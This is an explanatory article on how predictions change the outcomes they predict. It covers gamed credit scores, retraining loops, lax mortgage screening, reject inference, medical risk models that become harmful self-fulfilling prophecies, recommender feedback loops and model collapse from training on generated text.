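The researchers then fitted two kinds of scoring rule. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted a characteristic when nobody had a reason to change them. The robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how people would change their behaviour in response, and its weights minimised the error after those changes. For income, the standard rule paid 0.6 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.4 cents per outgoing text and paid a little for incoming texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for outgoing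 texts to 0.1 cents and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

In the last stage, a random draw decided which rule applied and whether participants could see it. The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics, measured as the difference between what the rule paid people and what they should have received. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

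| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent, while switching to the robust version and disclosing that raised the error by only 9.3 percent. When both rules were disclosed, the robust one's error was 11 percent lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For the income rule alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

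Secrecy worked well in the short run. When participants knew only that the app was looking for high earners, they placed slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were not statistically significant. Across all the secret rules, only 39 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75 percent for disclosed rules. But the researchers made sure that nobody faced a secret rule after seeing a disclosed rule for the same characteristic, and participants had little time to learn by trial and error, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months.

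Even without gaming, phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a strong credit score would lose to gaming. The model of gaming also predicted the robust rule's error better than the standard rule's. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64, so a lender that relied on the model alone would have overestimated the damage.

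The method requires experiments that few lenders have run. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward, but the correlation between the guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. Lenders also tend to see each applicant once, whereas the app followed people for weeks. In an online appendix from August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues repeated the estimates using one randomly chosen week per person. The costs averaged over many such draws were almost identical to the original ones, although a single draw would be much noisier.

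### Retraining as a response to gaming

Lenders usually respond to gaming by keeping the score secret and retraining it often. Björkegren and colleagues simulated what could happen to a rule based on three behaviours, where the best predictor is also the easiest to fake. Half of the 10,000 simulated people can fake behaviour ten times as easily as the rest.

| Version of the rule | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error in use |
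|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Second | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Third | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Fourth | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first version of the rule relies on the behaviour that is easy to fake, so people fake it. The second version relies on the other behaviours instead, so people stop faking the easy one. That behaviour then looks reliable again, and the third version goes back to it. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each version fits the latest data well but fails once it is in use. The robust rule performs worst on the data used to fit it, so a developer who compared the rules on those data would reject it.

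The researchers chose these numbers to show how much damage gaming can do. When they used the behaviour they had measured in Kenya, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually did worse than it would have without retraining. The robust rule is designed to allow for how its own weights will change the data, whereas retraining treats each new dataset as fixed. In the theory's terms, the robust rule is meant to be performatively optimal.

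### Lenders who stopped checking

Lenders can also change what a score means. Before about 2000, American mortgage lenders often kept the loans they made, so they had good reason to find out whether a borrower's job was secure. Securitisation weakened that reason, because lenders sold their loans to be bundled into bonds, and the bonds' investors saw only a few reported facts, such as each borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

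In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation spread, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained less than a tenth of the variation in interest rates at the start of the period and almost half by the end. The interest rate also became a worse predictor of default, presumably because it no longer reflected anything else the lender had learned.

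Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want loans of the same size. Sixty have secure jobs and a 5 percent risk of default, and 40 have insecure jobs and a 25 percent risk. A lender that checks their jobs lends only to the 60 with secure jobs, and three of them default. A model fitted to these loans predicts a 5 percent risk for people with this score. If the lender then stops checking jobs and lends to all 100 applicants, 13 default. The scores and loan sizes are the same as before, so comparing the model's old and new inputs would not show that the default rate had risen.

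Rajan and colleagues found errors of this kind in real loans. They fitted a default model to mortgages from years of low securitisation and used it to predict defaults in years of high securitisation. The model predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most. Falling house prices after 2006 also caused many defaults, but a general fall in prices would not obviously produce that pattern.

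More direct evidence comes from mortgages to borrowers with credit scores around 620, a common cutoff in the industry. Loans just above the cutoff were easier to sell. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) found that they defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than loans just below it, although a higher score should mean a lower risk. *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) disputes that securitisation was the reason. It found similar jumps in default at cutoffs where the share of loans sold did not jump, and argues that lenders used the cutoff as a rule of thumb for deciding whom to examine closely. Under either explanation, lenders examined applicants above the cutoff less carefully, which made those applicants' scores a worse guide to default.

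### Applicants with no repayment record

A lender can observe this change only if it makes the loans. While it rejects the 40 applicants with insecure jobs, its records contain 60 loans and three defaults, so the model's prediction of 5 percent looks accurate, even though the risk for the whole group is 13 percent. The error would matter if the lender replaced its staff with the model.

Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest method applies the existing model to them and adds the predictions to the training data. In the example, the model predicts two defaults among the 40 rejected applicants. The enlarged dataset then has five defaults among 100 people, so the estimated default rate is still 5 percent.

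Another method gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected ones. This works if the lender made its decisions using only information that the model also has, and if it approved at least some applicants of every kind. The first condition, which statisticians call missing at random, is false here because the lender also looked at people's jobs. Every approved borrower with this credit score has a secure job, so no set of weights can raise the estimate above 5 percent.

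Some lenders assume that rejected applicants are riskier by a fixed factor. If the factor is three, the 40 applicants would have six defaults, and the estimate for the group would rise to 9 percent. A factor of five would give the correct 13 percent, but the lender could not learn this from its records. More elaborate methods model approval and default together. They work best when something affects approval but not repayment, such as the random assignment of applications to strict and lenient loan officers. Otherwise, they depend heavily on assumptions about the shape of the data. *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) concluded that reject inference cannot work reliably without such assumptions or additional information.

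A lender can check these methods by lending to some people at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an online lender of small consumer loans that granted 1,967 loans without using its scoring model. Of these borrowers, 66 percent defaulted, compared with 39 percent of those the lender approved in the normal way. These were unusually risky loans, so a bank with few defaults might see a smaller gap.

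Kozodoi and colleagues found that even their improved form of reject inference made the scoring model only modestly better. Correcting the evaluation helped more. They estimated how well a model would do on all applicants, not only approved ones, and used the result to decide how many to approve. By their estimate, this would raise profit by about 8 percent. An older study, *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2004), used data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone and also found little benefit from the usual methods.

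### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

Ordinary loan records cannot show how interest rates affect default, because lenders charge higher rates to people they already consider risky. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest including the interest rate in the default model, but the rate's estimated effect would then partly reflect the lender's judgement of the borrower. Separating the two requires rates that vary for reasons unrelated to risk.

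In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the effect of a loan's interest rate on repayment from the kind of person a high-rate loan attracts. A South African consumer lender mailed 58,000 former clients offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Some of those who accepted then learned that they would pay a lower rate than the one in the letter. Karlan and Zinman compared people who had accepted the same offer but paid different rates. The rate itself had a fairly weak effect on repayment. Promising cheaper future loans to those who repaid on time had a stronger effect.

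A bank in Mexico randomly assigned credit-card customers annual rates between 15 and 45 percent. *Expanding Financial Access via Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) found that even differences this large had little effect on default. These two trials provide strong evidence for the customers they covered, because they assigned rates at random.

The effect can be larger when interest makes up most of a big monthly payment. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, studied American mortgages whose rates fell sharply on dates set in the contracts. Halving a borrower's payment cut the risk of falling behind by about 55 percent. The rate cuts were not randomly assigned, but borrowers did not choose their timing. Many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, so the result may not apply to ordinary loans.

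For small consumer loans, the feedback strength is probably well below 1. Suppose a bank adds one point of interest for each percentage point of predicted risk, and 30 extra points of interest raise the default rate by three percentage points. The feedback strength is 0.1. If the bank predicts a 20 percent risk for applicants whose risk at the standard rate is 12 percent, its eight-point surcharge raises their default rate only to 12.8 percent. A routine calibration check would reveal that the prediction was too high.

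## Why can a medical risk model look accurate while it harms patients?

A medical risk model estimates a patient's chance of an event such as a heart attack, kidney failure or death, often to help doctors decide whom to treat. Doctors treat people to change what would otherwise happen, so a prediction that leads to treatment can greatly affect the outcome, whereas in credit a higher interest rate seems to cause few extra defaults.

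A model can look accurate while it harms patients if doctors withhold effective care from the people it rates as poor prospects. Those people then do badly, which makes the model's ranking look more accurate. As the hospital readmissions example showed, a helpful model can look inaccurate because it prevents the events it predicts. Retraining such a model can lead doctors to stop a treatment that works. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. The main finding from a working hospital concerns a related problem, in which some of a model's accuracy seems to have come from what doctors already suspected.

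### One model in three hospitals

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as having a 50 percent risk of some event and gives the other 800 a 5 percent risk. Both figures are correct under usual care, so 100 flagged and 40 unflagged patients have the event.

When a model gives each patient one of two scores, its discrimination is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 100 of 140. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 760 of 860. The average is 0.80.

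Doctors at the first hospital give the flagged patients an extra treatment that halves their risk. This prevents 50 events, but the model now appears to overstate the flagged group's risk twofold, and its discrimination falls to 0.70.

The second hospital is short of staff, and its doctors withhold the usual care from flagged patients because they expect poor results. The group's risk rises to 80 percent, so 60 more people have the event. Discrimination rises to 0.88. A calibration check would show 80 percent actual risk against the predicted 50 percent, but the staff could easily conclude that the model had underestimated how ill these patients were. If they refit it, it will predict 80 percent and be calibrated as well. The refitted model is performatively stable, and its predictions seem to justify withholding care.

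The third hospital starts like the first, then retrains the model on the treated patients. The new version predicts a 25 percent risk for the flagged group. Because the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 30 percent, it stops treating the group, which then has 50 events again.

| Situation | Predicted risk of flagged group | Actual risk | Total events | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
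| Usual care | 50% | 50% | 140 | 0.80 |
| Extra treatment | 50% | 25% | 90 | 0.70 |
| Usual care withheld | 50% | 80% | 200 | 0.88 |
| Retrained, extra treatment stops | 25% | 50% | 140 | 0.80 |

At the third hospital, discrimination rises from 0.70 back to 0.80 when the treatment stops, so an operator who watched only that figure would think retraining had repaired the model.

### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

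In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call a model like the second hospital's a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They define a model as self-fulfilling if its discrimination stays the same or rises after deployment, and as harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before deployment. They proved that a model can be both, and worked out when this happens in a simplified setting.

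The setting has one treatment and one yes-or-no feature that divides patients into two groups. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group on one side of a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same. Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in discrimination shows whether that group did better or worse.

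| Before the model | With the model | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

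In the first row, for example, the high-risk group loses its treatment while nothing changes for the low-risk group. Discrimination can then rise only if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, which means the high-risk patients do worse. The second hospital fits this row. The first hospital fits the last row, where falling discrimination is a sign that patients benefited.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the danger with radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre gives it only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and people with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

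In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 percent of the slow-growing group and 40 percent of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without it, survival stays at 60 percent in the slow-growing group but drops to 25 percent in the fast-growing group. If the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, the model's discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

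If a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients the model predicts will do well, the model will be self-fulfilling no matter how well it performed on old data. Whether it does harm depends on what doctors did before. High-risk patients lose a treatment that helped them if doctors used to treat everyone, while low-risk patients gain one if doctors used to treat no one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen under many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were moderate and similar in both groups, and discrimination sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Because the patients were invented, these calculations don't measure how common such models are in hospitals.

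Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital that gives intensive rehabilitation only to the knee-replacement patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, as the model predicted.

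Real treatment decisions are rarely as simple as the proof assumes. A hospital may already have treated half of its high-risk patients, or its mix of patients may change in the same year, and the table can then give the wrong answer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper trial.

### Can a useful model stay calibrated?

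A calibration gap does not show that a model is harming patients, because one appeared at the first hospital, where the model was helping, as well as at the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data will develop such a gap after deployment unless, for every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

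A model calibrated on the old data predicts a 50 percent risk for a group in which half had the event. If that prediction is still correct after deployment, half of the group still has the event, so whatever the doctors changed did not affect the group's risk.

"Useless" is too strong, because the theorem concerns only the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours and continued to treat the others. If radiotherapy does not extend the lives of those who no longer received it, the survival model would stay calibrated, yet those patients would avoid the side effects.

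With more than two groups, opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose that a new treatment lowers the risk from 50 to 30 percent for half of the 200 flagged patients but raises it to 70 percent for the other half. The model would still be calibrated at 50 percent, and the total number of events would be the same as before, even though every patient's risk changed. A hospital that could tell the two halves apart could prevent 20 events by treating only the first half.

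### Updating a model on treated patients

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley and colleagues, 2020) analyses mathematically what happens when developers refit a score that doctors have acted on. Successive scores may settle or alternate forever, like the retrained models discussed earlier. The third hospital's scores alternate because, after doctors stop the treatment, the next retraining puts the risk at 50 percent, so they resume it. The yearly number of events therefore alternates between 90 and 140.

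A score that stabilizes after repeated retraining can also cause harm. Suppose that doctors treat flagged patients more intensively the higher their score, so that every 10 points of predicted risk lower the actual risk by 5 points from its untreated level of 50 percent. When the first score is 50 percent, treatment lowers the actual risk to 25 percent. Retraining then gives scores of 25, 37.5 and 31.25 percent, and later scores approach 33.3 percent. At that point the score is calibrated, but patients get less treatment than they did under the first version, and about 67 of the 200 have the event each year instead of 50. The score now estimates the risk that remains after treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment.

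Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse results. Suppose the developers at the third hospital fit each version to all the data since the start, with equal numbers of patients from every year. After one untreated and one treated year, the estimate for the flagged group is 37.5 percent, so treatment continues. It stops only when the average falls to 30 percent, which happens every fifth year. This estimate is wrong about the latest patients because it includes data from earlier years. A model fitted only to the latest year describes those patients exactly, but it stops treatment for the flagged group every other year. One proposed remedy is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whose treatment does not depend on the score.

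### Wrong predictions of death that come true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines retraining in a situation like the second hospital's. A model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The doctors believe it and switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the illness. The patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records.

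A false positive is a patient whom the model flags as likely to die but who would have survived. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die in any case, and the model flags 20 percent of the other 900, producing 180 false positives. If the doctors trust every prediction and all 180 die, the records contain 280 deaths and no false positives.

Adam and colleagues simulated this loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10 percent of whom had died. They fitted a logistic regression to a tenth of the records and updated it with batches from another 70 percent. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death in a new batch, the simulation changed the patient's outcome to death. After each update, the researchers reset the model's cutoff to flag 20 percent of the recorded survivors in all the data so far. They kept the last fifth of the records unaltered for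 testing.

On those test records, the false positive rate started at 20 percent and kept rising, while discrimination stayed about the same. The 1,000 patients show why. Once the records list 180 would-be survivors as deaths, only 720 recorded survivors remain. To flag 20 percent of them, the hospital must lower its cutoff and flag another 144 people. It would then flag 324 of the 900 patients who could have survived, or 36 percent. The ranking of patients need not change at all. (Older records from before the model's deployment slow this process.)

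A real hospital could not measure the increase in this way, because it has no record of who would have lived with different care.

How quickly the false positive rate rose depended heavily on how the model was updated. It rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the newest batch of data, and slowest when they used all the data, including the original training records. Refitting on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had found it best for adapting to a new record system.

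In a separate test, Adam and colleagues updated a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, every year. With the feedback loop, the updated model had lower discrimination than a model fitted to the first two years of data and never changed. Without the loop, yearly updating was much better than never updating. A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), notes that never updating is often not a long-term option, because patient populations, disease definitions and best practices all change.

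The simulation combined real pat records with assumed responses by doctors. Its most extreme results occur only if doctors believe every prediction of death and if every wrongly flagged patient dies as a result. False positives rose much less when the simulated doctors were sceptical of the model.

### A simulation of successful treatment

Successful treatment can also distort the records. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this effect with data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. In the simulation, doctors prevented a set share, from 5 to 75 percent, of the deaths and kidney injuries that a model correctly predicted. Those patients' records then showed the warning signs followed by a good outcome.

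In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten periods and retrained a model that predicts death after each one, with the cutoff set to detect 90 percent of deaths. Even when doctors prevented only 5 percent of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining reduced discrimination from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent in this scenario in the final version of the study, published in 2023.

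Successful treatment may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. At the lowest treatment rate, staff prevent 5 percent of the 90 deaths the model detects, which changes four or five outcomes. At a specificity of 0.44, the model correctly rates 396 of the 900 survivors as safe, and about four of them die from neglect. Neglect could therefore account for nearly half of the changed outcomes. Its share of the drop in discrimination may be even larger, because these deaths occur among the patients with the lowest scores.

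In the second scenario, a model used to prevent kidney injury at the Mount Sinai hospitals changed the records that developers later used to build a model that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. When doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, the training data contained 185 fewer deaths. The new model's discrimination was 0.83 instead of 0.86, a drop few operators would worry about, but its specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

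The third scenario had two models in use at once. When a doctor acts on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other prediction may no longer apply. According to ACP Internist, this reduced the models' effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs: giving the model data on which patients' care had changed because of a prediction, and leaving those patients out of the training data. Both helped somewhat, but in the second scenario neither made a noticeable difference at high treatment rates. The third hospital in the earlier example may explain why. If doctors treat all 200 flagged patients, leaving them out removes every high-risk patient from the data. Recording their treatment does not help much either, because there are no untreated high-risk patients to compare them with.

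### Evidence from working hospitals

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops, in which biased predictions affect future training data, as "not yet observed in healthcare". Direct evidence is still scarce, partly because some health systems make little use of models that could cause such loops. The biomedical informatician Ian Simpson told the Science Media Centre in April 2025 that models predicting patients' outcomes were not widely used in Britain's National Health Service. He thought the problem was less serious for diagnostic tools, which were more common.

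The best-documented case from a deployed system concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use. The evaluation covered 77,000 adults admitted to the university's own hospitals. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and give antibiotics, and these actions enter the patient's record. A model that uses the record can then give the patient a high score because a doctor already suspects sepsis.

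The researchers first evaluated all the predictions the model made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and found a discrimination of 0.62. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, discrimination fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Including the later predictions therefore makes the model look more useful than it is, because a warning is most useful before anyone suspects the illness.

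Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a widely used sepsis model might have done poorly in an earlier evaluation partly because treatment succeeded, as at the first hospital. Successful treatment cannot explain the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because both figures come from the same hospital stays and differ only in when the predictions were made. But the drop doesn't show that the model harmed anyone.

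### Testing the treatment policy

Hospitals can still use predictive models despite these results. In University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers behind the hospital simulation, says, "We should not view predictive models as unreliable." He argues that models need regular maintenance and that hospitals must monitor their effects as well as their performance. A prediction also remains valid as long as doctors don't change how they treat patients. A hospital could rely on the example model's figure of 140 events if it used the model only to plan how many beds it would need.

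If the model is supposed to change treatment, accuracy on old data can at least limit the possible benefit. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, give a formula for models that make one prediction per patient:

events prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives,

where the true positives are the flagged patients who would have the event without the new treatment, and ρ is their risk with the treatment divided by their risk without it. In the example, there are 100 true positives and ρ is 0.5, so treatment prevents 50 events. It could never prevent more than 100, however good it was.

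The formula also lets a hospital compare two models, but only if the treatment works equally well for everyone. If treatment halves every patient's risk, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 events and one with 80 prevents 40. But if the first model mostly finds patients who are too ill to benefit much, and treatment cuts their risk by only a tenth, it prevents 10 events. The less sensitive model, which still prevents 40, is then better. Models that update their predictions every hour are even harder to evaluate on old records, because an alert changes the patient's care and therefore the later measurements.

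Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model. The hospital then compares the outcomes of all patients treated by doctors with and without access. For every 1,000 patients, such a trial would find about 90 events with the model and 140 without it at the first hospital, and about 200 with it and 140 without it at the second. Comparing a hospital's results before and after deployment is less reliable because other policies may have changed at the same time.

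Schuler and colleagues point out that a hospital can also run the model in the control group with its alerts switched off. The hospital could then see how often patients with high scores have the outcome under usual care, and so learn their risk without the new treatment. It could use this to fit a model that predicts two risks for each flagged patient, 50 percent without treatment and 25 percent with it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour models of this kind, which need either large trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Such a model would have prevented the third hospital's mistake, because the lower figure would have applied only to treated patients.

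A trial's result applies to a particular model and rule for acting on its predictions. The third hospital kept its rule of treating patients whose predicted risk was above 30 percent, but retraining the model changed which patients were treated. A successful trial of the original model would not have shown that the retrained one was safe. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance.

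## Does a model get worse when it is trained on its own output?

A hospital's risk model affects its future training data by influencing what doctors do. A language model can write future training data directly, because people now publish a lot of generated text and developers train new models on web pages. The problem arose earlier in recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show each user, because they learn from clicks and people can only click on what the system shows them.

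Models get worse when each version is trained only on the previous version's output. In experiments with small models, keeping the original data prevents most of the damage, although rare cases can still disappear. About a quarter of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, but there is no clear evidence that this has harmed released models.

### Recommenders that change people's tastes

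*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls a loop degenerate if a user's interests drift without limit from where they started. In the simplest version of the model, clicking an item raises the user's interest in it, and ignoring the item lowers that interest. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score measures interest.

Suppose a user's score for cooking videos is 1, which means a 73 percent chance of a click. Each time the user is shown a cooking video, the score rises by 0.01 if they click and falls by 0.01 if they don't. The user clicks more often than not, so the score rises on average. After about 500 showings, the chance of a click is about 99 percent. If the chance had started at 27 percent, it would have fallen below 1 percent.

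Jiang and colleagues prove that this drift is hard to avoid if the system keeps showing the same item. Their proof assumes only that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and that interest below that level always has a chance of falling further.

They also simulated five recommenders, each of which picked 5 of 100 items at every step. One picked at random. Under the other four, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. Interests changed fastest under the recommender that always picked the items to which the user's interest responded most, and this recommender also maximised clicks in the long run. They changed next fastest under the one that knew the user's current interests exactly. An operator who tracked clicks and prediction errors would have seen only good results.

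The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new items, at least in proportion to the number of recommendations, so that no item had to appear endlessly. A little randomness could backfire by exposing the user to items they would come to like even faster.

These users were simulated, and real users' interests are harder to observe than their clicks. Jiang and colleagues cite conflicting field evidence. On the film site MovieLens, the range of films recommended and watched narrowed over time, but on Facebook, people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

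### When a bias grows and when it levels off

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a more direct loop, in which a model's labels become training data. Suppose a collection of photos of female healthcare workers contains two nurses for every doctor, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse. Users post some photos with the model's labels and others with their own, and the developer retrains on all of them. If the model supplies 80 percent of the new labels, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67 percent towards 93 percent. A model that picked labels at random, in the same proportions as its training data, would keep the share at 67 percent.

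Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model. Labelling everyone a nurse is right for 67 percent of the photos, while guessing in proportion is right for only 56 percent. If the developer tested the first model on the new data, it would appear 93 percent accurate.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Let δ be the most by which a model's labels exaggerate the bias in its training data, and suppose that in each round people add m labels and the model adds k. The extra bias never exceeds

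δ × (m + k)/m.

The bias is limited because people's labels keep diluting the model's. If the model's labels are b points more biased than people's, the data as a whole are b × k/(m + k) points more biased, and the next model adds at most δ to that. Setting b equal to b × k/(m + k) + δ gives the formula. When the model supplies 80 percent of the labels, the factor is 5, so a δ of one point can add at most five points of bias. If people stop adding labels, there is no limit. The proof also assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset gets larger.

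In experiments with 80 percent model labels, the bias grew little where δ was small. An image classifier started with data in which half the pictures showed dogs, and the share it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 points over 90 rounds. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold, so someone tracking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias. A model that described scenes such as cooking had a much larger δ. On activities for which about 70 percent of the people in the training images were women, it labelled 90 percent of people as female at first and 97 percent after 16 rounds.

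Taori and Hashimoto also compared two ways of generating text. Sampling draws each word at random from the likely ones, while beam search looks for the most probable passage. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

### How rare cases disappear

Sampling keeps proportions steady on average, but it can still lose rare cases. Suppose a model learns from 100 texts, one of which is about beekeeping, and reproduces the proportions perfectly. It then writes 100 new texts, which are the only training data for the next model. Each new text has a 1 percent chance of being about beekeeping, so there is a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that none of them are. If that happens, the next model gives beekeeping a probability of zero. Later models cannot recover the topic,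 because their training data does not include it.

If the topic survives one round, it can still disappear in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and 84 percent after ten. Eventually all 100 texts will be about the same topic. Each topic's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so beekeeping has a 99 percent chance of disappearing. But if the whole process were repeated many times, the average share of beekeeping texts would stay at 1 percent after every round, because a few runs would end up with many of them.

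A larger dataset makes beekeeping less likely to disappear, but proportionately rarer topics are still at the same risk. A topic that appears once in a dataset of a million texts has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output varies little and no longer resembles the original data. Sampling error is the main cause, but errors also build up if a model is too simple to represent the data or training fails to find the best fit.

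### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They continued its training, or fine-tuned it, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They then fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. They measured performance by perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. It was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

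When later generations learned only from generated text, perplexity rose, though the models still learned part of the task. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly. In one example of collapse, a ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

The experiment used beam search, which may have caused some of the damage, since Taori and Hashimoto had found it much less stable than sampling. Shumailov and colleagues tried discouraging repeated phrases, but this made the later models perform even worse.

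In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that new data normally add to old data instead of replacing them. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size as the original, which either replaced the existing data or was added to them before the next model was trained. The error on held-out stories rose with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. To test whether accumulation helped only because it gave later models more data, the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with increasing amounts of generated text. The error still rose, though more slowly.

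Their analysis of linear regression shows why keeping the old data helps. Let e be the squared error that comes from learning from one noisy dataset. With replacement, every generation adds another e, so the error after n generations is n × e. With accumulation, the newest dataset is only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the model by 1/n as much and adds only e/n² to the squared error:

total error = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

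After ten generations, this is 1.55e instead of 10e, and it never exceeds about 1.64e.

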